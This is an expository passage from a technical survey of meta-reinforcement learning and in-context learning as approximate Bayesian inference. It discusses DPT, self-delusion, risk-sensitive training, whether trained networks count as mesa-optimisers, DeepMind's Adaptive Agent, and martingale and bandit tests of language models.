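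The transformer's context must be long enough to include the source's improvement. In experiments, the transformer learned a near-optimal procedure only when the context covered two to four episodes. Editing the records could also make it learn faster than its source. Keeping only every tenth episode meant that each recorded episode showed about ten episodes' worth of improvement over the last, and the transformer learned to improve in larger steps.

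One of their experiments shows how the training signal affects generalisation. It used a ten-armed bandit in which the reward was under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test. A transformer trained on UCB's records still did nearly as well as UCB at test, while RL² did well on the training distribution but generalised less well to the reversed one. The objectives help to explain the difference. Training on return favours an agent that tries odd arms first, whereas UCB has no such preference for the transformer to copy.

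*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) analyses this kind of training in a framework with two algorithms, one that collects the context and one that supplies the actions to imitate. DPT is a special case in which the second algorithm always gives the best action.

### Why an agent's own actions aren't evidence about the task

Imitation can go badly wrong if the context contains actions by someone who knew the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. In the training records, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network that has learned these records perfectly will predict a prize after any choice, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the network has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the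 prize is inside, although the true probability is still 1/2. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

If an expert took action a and the result was o, the correct posterior is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor counts the action as evidence. If the agent chose the action without knowing the task, that factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causality and marks an action as an intervention, so the agent can learn from the action's result but not from having taken the action.

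When rewards are noisy, self-delusion can make the network more confident in an arm after it loses. Suppose one of two arms wins with probability 0.8 and the other 0.2, and the expert pulls the better arm 90% of the time. The network starts at 50:50 and pulls arm 1, which loses. The probability that arm 1 is better should fall to 0.20. But if the network treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds in favour of arm 1 by 9 and the loss divides them by only 4, so the probability rises to 0.69. After a second losing pull of arm 1, it rises to 0.84, when it should be 0.06.

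Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the network choose every action and using the expert only for labels. An RL² agent avoids it too, because its training histories contain its own actions, which cancel out of the posterior. For DPT, Lee and colleagues require that the actions in each training record depend only on earlier entries in that record, not on hidden knowledge of the task. When they broke this rule by mixing expert actions into the records, the trained network behaved like a pessimistic rule, favoring arms with plenty of data. Such pessimism is sensible for interpreting an expert's record, but harmful when the agent collected the data itself.

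The modified DPT deliberately makes an exception for its list, where it treats the agent's own actions as an expert's, but only to keep the agent following the same sampled task until the episode ends.

Self-delusion may also explain why a baseline failed in experiments by Laskin and colleagues. They trained a transformer only on expert behaviour, and in most environments it failed to explore or learn. They attribute this to its training data showing no learning progress. But when they prompted it with a record of a mediocre policy, it mostly continued at that level, as we would expect from a network that treats every recorded action as an expert's.

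### Training for sensitivity to risk and ambiguity

Bayes-optimal agents are risk-neutral, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* describes a way to train agents that are sensitive to how much the return varies. The agent still learns to maximise average return, but the training environment changes the odds in response to the agent's own value estimates. If action a normally leads to outcome o with probability T(o|a), and the agent values that outcome at V(o), the new probability is

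ρ(o | a) = T(o | a) e^{βV(o)} / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A negative β makes outcomes the agent values highly less likely, so the agent learns to be cautious. For small β, the value it learns for an action is approximately the mean plus β times the variance.

If a bet pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, setting β = −1 lowers the chance of winning during training to 0.12 and the average payoff to −0.76. The agent therefore learns to prefer a guaranteed payoff of 0. It would accept the bet only if the true chance of winning were above 0.88.

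The researchers tested this with LSTM agents that chose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. At test time, one urn contained only white marbles, and the other contained each of the 66 possible mixtures in turn. Agents trained with β = −1 chose the white urn for most mixtures, and agents trained with higher values of β chose the mixed urn more often. The pattern also held when agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws. Agents trained with β = 0 were nearly, but not exactly, risk-neutral.

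The paper treats ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the odds of a gamble, separately from risk, where it does. To detect ambiguity, the researchers trained 20 agents on the familiar marble colours and measured how much their value estimates disagreed. The estimates disagreed more when there were more marbles of an unfamiliar colour. The researchers then trained another agent that saw only the mean and spread of these estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the first 20 agents had never seen, with a reward that the researchers set.

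They tested the whole system on yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents. The system avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had given a reward of −1, and preferred those urns if blue marbles had given a reward of 1 or 2. A similar system in a gridworld learned to collect or avoid new grey marbles in the same way.

The paper argues that no single prior can explain ambiguity aversion, citing an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. People who prefer an urn with known contents keep preferring it when the winning colour changes, so they can't simply believe that the other urn holds too few marbles of one colour. The marble experiments don't include this change. The system may simply have learned that unfamiliar colours usually pay badly, or well, and expected the same of yellow, which would also explain the results. A Bayesian whose prior covered new colours could learn that too.

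### When the best policy is not to learn

An agent that always takes the safe option may look risk-averse, but an agent that cares only about average reward can do the same if its trials are short. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied two arms, one of which always pays 0. The other arm's mean reward comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, and each pull adds noise with standard deviation σ_l. If the agent tries the uncertain arm n times in a trial of T pulls and then commits to the arm that looks better, its expected total is

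−n + (T − n) E[μ · 1(μ̂_n > 0)],

where μ is the uncertain arm's true mean, μ̂_n is the agent's estimate after n pulls, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there is no noise and σ_p is 1. A single pull then reveals μ, which is positive in 16% of tasks. The expectation in the formula is 0.083, so in a ten-pull trial the agent loses 1 on average by trying the arm and gains only 9 × 0.083 = 0.75 on average over the remaining nine pulls. It should therefore pull the safe arm every time. Trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile only in trials of 14 pulls or more. An agent that knew μ from the start would earn 0.83 on average in the ten-pull trial, so the information has value, but less than the expected loss from the pull needed to get it.

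Lange and Sprekeler call this the optimal strategy, but with noisy rewards it is only approximately optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent could stop exploring early after a few bad results, so exploration is worth slightly more than the value the formula gives.

They trained RL² agents across a range of σ_p and σ_l. As the formula predicts, some agents learned to explore and others learned to choose the safe arm regardless of the task. More agents learned to explore when trials were longer. In the exploring agent they examined, the hidden state settled to one of two values depending on which arm was better, while in the agent with a fixed response it settled to the same value in both cases.

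Near the boundary, the two strategies earn almost the same return, and training can end at either. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on settings just inside the region where exploring is optimal. Some never pulled the uncertain arm, while others explored to varying degrees. Further from the boundary, all the networks adopted similar strategies. A fixed response is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion, because it may be the best response to a short trial, or training may have stopped at the worse of the two strategies.

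### Why choices can't separate the prior from the objective

The risk-averse urn agents maximised average reward in an environment with unfavourable odds, so we could call them either cautious or pessimistic. A similar but exact ambiguity affects ordinary training on return.

Let task i have prior probability P_i, and let J_i(π) be the expected return of policy π in that task. Now multiply the training reward in task i by a positive number c_i, without changing anything the agent observes. The objective becomes

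Σ_i P_i c_i J_i(π) = Z Σ_i Q_i J_i(π), where Z = Σ_j P_j c_j and Q_i = P_i c_i / Z.

The numbers Q_i are positive and sum to one, so they form a prior. Z is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so training with the weighted rewards ranks policies in the same order as training with the original rewards and prior Q. The optimal policies are the same, and the expected gradients differ only by the factor Z.

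For example, suppose two tasks have equal priors and reward weights of 1 and 2. Then Z = 1.5, and the equivalent priors are 1/3 and 2/3. The left arm gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, while the right arm gives 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The agent has one pull. Without the weights, left is worth 0.5 and right 0.4. With them, left is still worth 0.5 but right 0.8. Under priors of 1/3 and 2/3 and the original rewards, left is worth 0.33 and right 0.53. Weighting the rewards and changing the priors therefore both make right worth 1.6 times as much as left.

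An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether it considers the second task more likely or more important. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because new evidence multiplies both sets of weights by the same likelihoods. We can infer the prior from the choices only if we already know the objective, and vice versa.

The proof only works if the reward the agent observes stays the same while the training reward changes. RL² agents receive the reward as an input, and doubling that input could reveal the task.

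Forecasts can help distinguish the agent's priors from the reward weights. If the same agent also has to predict its observations, log-loss trains those predictions on how often each task occurs. In the example, a perfectly trained agent would make forecasts that match equal priors and choices that match priors of 1/3 and 2/3, and the difference would reveal the reward weights. This method doesn't work for an agent trained only on return, because it makes no such forecasts.

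In practice, this equivalence means that if two tasks are equally common but one gives 100 times the reward, training on total return weights it as if it had a 99% prior. Rescaling the rewards to a common range changes this implicit prior. Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the prior deliberately, by adjusting how often each task appears according to how well the current strategy does on it. This could make the trained agent sensitive to risk.

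### Whether the trained network searches

So far, "objective" has meant whatever the trained policy maximises. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term more strictly. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through a space of possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on some objective. The learning algorithm that trains a network is the base optimiser. If the trained network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal computation, not on its behaviour.

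Meta-trained agents sometimes act as if they are pursuing a goal. They give up reward now to earn more later, and they switch bandit arms when the evidence changes. An observer who assumes that an agent maximises expected return can often predict what it will do in situations where the observer has never seen it act. On one view, this predictive success is enough to say that the agent has an objective.

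The other reading is that the agent is a learned state machine with good responses built in. The best policy for two pulls, each of A or B, needs only three instructions: pull A first, pull A again after a win, and pull B after a loss. A machine with these instructions maximises expected return without comparing any plans. The outer loop has already made those comparisons while optimising the machine for return, so the machine is not an optimiser under the stricter definition. BAMCP has the same objective but does search, simulating many futures before each action.

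An observer can easily credit an agent with flexibility that belongs to its training. Lange and Sprekeler's agents explored more if they had been trained on longer trials, just as a planner would explore more with more time. But each agent had trained on only one trial length, so the adjustment took place in the outer loop. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy learned for one length may not generalise well to others.

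Describing an agent's behavior in Bayesian terms doesn't establish how the agent produces it. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a DPT-style pretrained transformer acts as if it formed a posterior, sampled a task from it and followed the best policy for that task. The theorem behind this description concerns only the resulting actions, so the network could compute the action probabilities directly, without representing a sampled task.

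Altering the reward input is a natural test, but the alteration has to be chosen carefully. Suppose we train an agent on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and uniform priors over the success rates, then swap the 0s and 1s it observes. It will probably settle on the arm with the lowest true average reward. This would show that it follows the reward signal rather than the true reward, but it wouldn't distinguish a planner from a state machine, since both would do this. The reversed success rates are also uniformly distributed, so the agent would see only histories that are normal in training.

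A better test changes the reward for a win. Suppose one arm wins 80% of the time and gives a reward of 1, while another wins 40% of the time and now gives 3. A planner that maximizes total reward should come to prefer the second arm, which averages 1.2 per pull compared with 0.8 for the first. A machine that only counts wins will stay with the first. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a planner might misread a reward of 3 if it had never seen one, and a state machine that adds up rewards instead of wins might choose correctly without planning.

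Researchers could test for search more directly in two ways. They could train a network to cope with extra computing steps before each choice, then check whether those steps improve its decisions most when it has to look further ahead. They could also look for internal predictions about the actions the agent is considering. As with belief states, decoding these predictions wouldn't be enough, so researchers would also need to change one and check whether the agent's choice changes as it would if the agent were comparing plans.

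The state-machine reading is the simpler explanation of the small bandit agents in this literature. Their short trials produce so few combinations of counts that a network can learn a good response to each without planning. The comparisons by Mikulik and colleagues support this reading but don't rule out search, because they covered states and outputs, not how the network computed its choices. Search becomes more plausible when there are too many possible histories for training to cover, because a general method of comparing plans could handle histories that were absent from training.

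## Evidence from large models and tasks without a known optimum

Coin predictors and small bandit agents are convenient to study because a computer can calculate the exact Bayesian answer for their tasks. Nobody can calculate it for an agent in a simulated 3D world or a language model reading a prompt. The theory still describes what perfect training would produce in these cases, but researchers have to judge the trained networks by indirect tests.

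### Testing without an exact solution

One test compares the agent with another that knows the task. The informed agent's return is only an upper limit, as explained earlier, so a shortfall is hard to interpret. In the five-pull choice between an unknown arm and one that pays 0.55, a trained agent that averaged 2.90 would earn 89% of the informed agent's return. Only about 2 percentage points of the 11-point shortfall would be avoidable, but finding that out requires the exact solution. In large tasks, the limit is also uncertain because it usually comes from another trained network, which may not be optimal.

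Researchers can test a predictor without a benchmark by checking whether its forecasts fit together as Bayes' rule requires. *BASIL* (2025) runs this consistency test on probabilities that language models state in words. It applies Bayes' rule to a model's own prior and compares the result with the posterior the model gives. For example, a model that gives a claim a 30% chance should move to 46% after receiving evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Passing such a test is necessary for Bayes-optimality but not sufficient. A predictor that forecasts 0.5 for every coin toss is consistent even if the coins are biased, because it is Bayesian under a prior that contains only fair coins.

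Researchers can also check whether an agent explores purposefully, meaning that it tries new options, avoids those it has ruled out, and stops exploring once it has identified the task. Such behavior shows that the agent isn't giving a fixed response, but many suboptimal agents also explore this way. In the five-pull example, First-Explore looks just as purposeful as the optimal policy but earns slightly less reward.

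### The Adaptive Agent

Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line of meta-learning methods through RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind trained AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. A task combines a layout, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. Some tasks hide all or part of the rules, so the agent has to experiment.

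An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, and a training trial has one to six episodes of the same task. (The DeepMind team swaps the terms "trial" and "episode".) AdA's memory persists between episodes. It is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its activations from earlier steps, and it covered 1,800 steps in the main single-agent experiment. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance.

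Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so the team used a curriculum. The better of two versions kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was highest and trained AdA only on those. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned partly by imitating a smaller agent that the team had already trained. Without this stage, a network with 265 million transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

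AdA's score improved with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. In one of these, it first tried different combinations of objects, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. Agents trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after 13 episodes. Agents with a longer memory, trained on up to 24 episodes, kept improving in trials of more than 30 minutes.

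These results are strong evidence that AdA learned to adapt, but they don't establish that it is Bayes-optimal. The scores are relative to a version of AdA that the team trained further on the test tasks, and that version may be far from the best possible. The scores also count only the last episode. An agent that earned nothing in five episodes and 1 in the sixth would outscore one that earned 0.9 in all six, even though the second agent's total return would be more than five times as high.

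The curriculum also makes it unclear which prior to use. AdA trained most on tasks that were difficult for it but learnable, and this selection changed as it improved. If the selection affects how often different hidden rules occur, the optimal policy for the training tasks differs from the optimal policy for the test tasks. Performance also rose with network size, memory length and the number of training tasks, which suggests that at least the smaller agents did not reach the best achievable performance.

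AdA's failures are equally hard to interpret. It couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so an ideal Bayesian with this prior might also fail, at least at first.

### What a "task" means for a language model

AdA was trained on tasks sampled from a generator, whereas a language model trains on text that was not produced by sampling tasks. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Yet after reading a few examples in a prompt, it can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning.

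Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability comes from the coherence of documents. To predict a long document well, a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through it. Given a prompt, it can infer the concept that the examples share. In the ideal case,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) P(answer | c, prompt),

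where c is the concept. This is the posterior predictive, with the concept in place of the task.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small synthetic dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. For ordinary text, the concept is something we posit to interpret the data. The log-loss argument still applies, so an ideal model's forecasts would match the conditional probabilities of the text distribution. But those forecasts would be the same whether we divided the distribution by topic, by author or not at all, so training on text doesn't determine a unique prior over tasks.

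The forecasts do determine a prior in one case. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor is exchangeable, meaning that it gives an infinite sequence the same probability in any order, its forecasts are those of a Bayesian with a unique prior over independent, identically distributed processes. For a coin, this is a prior over its bias. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) explains that the hidden parameter is then the value that the forecasts approach as the model generates an ever longer sequence. But *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable.

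*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors, depending on how they are trained. The successes on coins and regression therefore don't show that a language model handles similar data in the same way.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models with the martingale property, which Chen and colleagues later applied to bandit transformers. For a history z_1 … z_n, the condition is

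P(Z_{n+1} = z | z_1 … z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z | z_1 … z_n) for every k.

For example, a coin predictor with a uniform prior assigns probability 2/3 to heads after three heads and a tail. If it generates the next toss itself and adds it to the history, the forecast rises to 5/7 or falls to 4/7, but the average forecast stays at 2/3 because a made-up toss contains no information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model fills in the rest, its average forecast shouldn't change as it generates more results. When the forecast does change, the model is treating its own output as new evidence, which they call "introspective hallucinations".

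Researchers gave models 50 coin tosses, 100 draws from a normal distribution, or 80 short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Each model then generated many continuations. They checked whether the average drifted and whether each generated value was equally related to the next value and to later ones. They compared the results with the range expected from an exact Bayesian model sampled in the same way.

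With 25 generated coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent with 100 tosses. In the main test with draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient descriptions. A separate test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they observed more tosses. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

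Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. This follows if "Bayesian" means exact inference on exchangeable data. But long continuations are a harsh test of an approximate learner. If a model had a 1% chance of going off course at each step, 22% of continuations would do so within 25 steps and 63% within 100. They recognise this problem and try to limit it with short continuations and robust statistics, but the clearest violations in their coin experiments come from the longest continuations.

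An exact Bayesian can also fail the test if its prior includes processes that change over time. In the earlier example where two coins may be swapped before each toss, the correct forecast after three heads and three tails is 0.31 for the next toss but 0.48 for the toss ten places later. A language model's training data includes many number sequences with trends and switches, so even an ideal predictor of text might expect the data to change unless the prompt made clear that they came from one fixed source.

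A predictor can also pass even if its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses. Suppose its next forecast is always 0.8 times the current one, plus 0.2 if the toss was heads. Its expected next forecast equals its current one, so it passes. But starting from 0.5, it forecasts 0.48 after heads-tails and 0.52 after tails-heads. A Bayesian with a prior over fixed coins would make the same forecast after both sequences.

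Training after the initial text-prediction stage may also affect performance. On the coin-flip task, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain the difference. Instruction tuning changes the training objective, so we can no longer use the log-loss argument to determine the ideal forecasts.

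### How much the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate these conditions and ask how much accuracy the models lose as a result. They use the identity derived earlier, in which a predictor's excess log-loss equals its KL divergence from the Bayesian forecasts. For data whose order shouldn't matter, they split this excess loss into the part that averaging the forecasts over different orders removes and the part that remains.

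Suppose the correct forecast after one head and one tail is 0.5, but a model gives 0.4 after heads-tails and 0.6 after tails-heads. Each forecast has an expected log loss 0.020 nats higher than the correct forecast. The two forecasts average to 0.5, so the excess loss here comes entirely from sensitivity to order.

After 256 coin tosses, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. Each model's forecast was mixed with 1% of a uniform forecast to limit the penalty for extreme errors. An ideal learner would still lose about 0.003 bits on the next toss because it doesn't know the coin's exact bias. Adding this to the 7B model's excess loss gives 0.023 bits, roughly what an ideal learner would lose after only 32 tosses. The 7B model has learned the coin's bias fairly well, but it fails to use much of the evidence.

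Chlon and colleagues also found that the forecasts were closer to Bayesian ones than to observed frequencies. This test is easy to pass with few examples, because observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Their other supposedly non-Bayesian baseline adds one to each count, which is the Bayesian rule for a uniform prior.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in one continuous response. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The drift was smaller when the response began with answers the model had given independently, and when the model was fine-tuned to be consistent.

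Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages don't prove the martingale property. Even if the property held, it would show little here about learning from evidence, because repeated answers add no information about the question. For example, a model that picked an answer at random and then kept repeating it would pass the test perfectly.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to make the Bayesian assumption more accurate by shuffling the examples and filtering out generated data that violate it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends Bayesian models as a benchmark even for systems that only roughly approximate them, because knowing where a system departs from the ideal can be valuable.

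### Language models as bandit players

A language model that predicts accurately could still explore poorly. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023) points out that a model whose predictions match the correct posterior still has to plan for long-term reward. Training on text rewards the model for predicting what people wrote, not for earning a return, so the argument that a perfectly trained RL² agent is Bayes-optimal doesn't apply to language models trained this way.

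*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in a prompt. In the main version, one of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompts varied in their wording, in how they presented the history, and in whether they had the model reason step by step before choosing.

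Most combinations failed in one of two ways. Some models stopped pulling the best arm early on and never returned to it, while others kept pulling all the arms about equally often. Only GPT-4 succeeded, with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning and listed each arm's number of pulls and average reward. That list is a sufficient statistic, so the model did not have to summarize the history itself. The table shows results for trials of 200 pulls, with reward scaled from 0 for always pulling a worse arm to 1 for always pulling the best.

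| Agent | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, full list of results | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, summary for each arm | 3% | 0.54 |

The greedy rule abandoned the best arm in nearly half its runs but had about the same median reward as Thompson sampling. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore relied on the failure rate, which they expect to predict performance in longer trials. But each GPT-4 percentage comes from only 40 runs, so the apparent benefit of the summary is a difference of about four runs, which could easily be chance.

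A high failure rate doesn't prove that an agent is suboptimal for the trial it is playing, either. The Bayes-optimal policy in the five-pull example also gives up on the unknown arm after bad luck, even when that arm is better. Working out how often an agent should give up requires the exact solution for the prior and number of pulls.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with similar results. The agents were too greedy, favoured actions that appeared often in their history, and failed to act on knowledge they already had.

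### Language models trained to explore

Fine-tuning a language model on bandits or games gives it an explicit task distribution again. If the objective is return over a whole trial, the RL² argument applies to fine-tuning. In *When Greedy Wins*, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits with 50 pulls per trial. On average, the models performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in trials six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

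Greedier play may be optimal in 50-pull trials but not in 300-pull trials. The researchers could check this on a smaller problem. With two arms that pay 0 or 1, 50 pulls produce only 316,251 combinations of wins and losses, so a computer could find the Bayes-optimal policy. Comparing the trained models with that policy would show whether they stop exploring too soon.

One of their training signals also changes the problem by scoring each pull from 0 for the worst arm in the bandit to 1 for the best. The paper argues that this reduces noise without changing the optimal policy, which is true within a single bandit. Across many bandits, though, it gives the choice between arms with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 the same weight as the choice between arms with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. By the earlier result on reward weights, this affects the optimal policy in the same way as changing the prior.

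*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* covers tasks other than bandits. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on trials of up to three attempts at the same problem. After each failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, and its next prompt includes the reflection and a record of the attempt. Training rewards actions for success in later attempts, multiplying the reward by 0.6 for each attempt of delay. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated web shop.

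Minesweeper and the shop hide information, so a failed attempt can reveal something about the task. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so a perfect planner that knew the rules would solve any solvable puzzle the first time. The improvement in Sokoban must therefore come at least partly from better use of limited computation, such as noticing that a plan failed and trying another. An agent can improve in this way without being uncertain about the task, so improvement alone isn't evidence of Bayesian inference.
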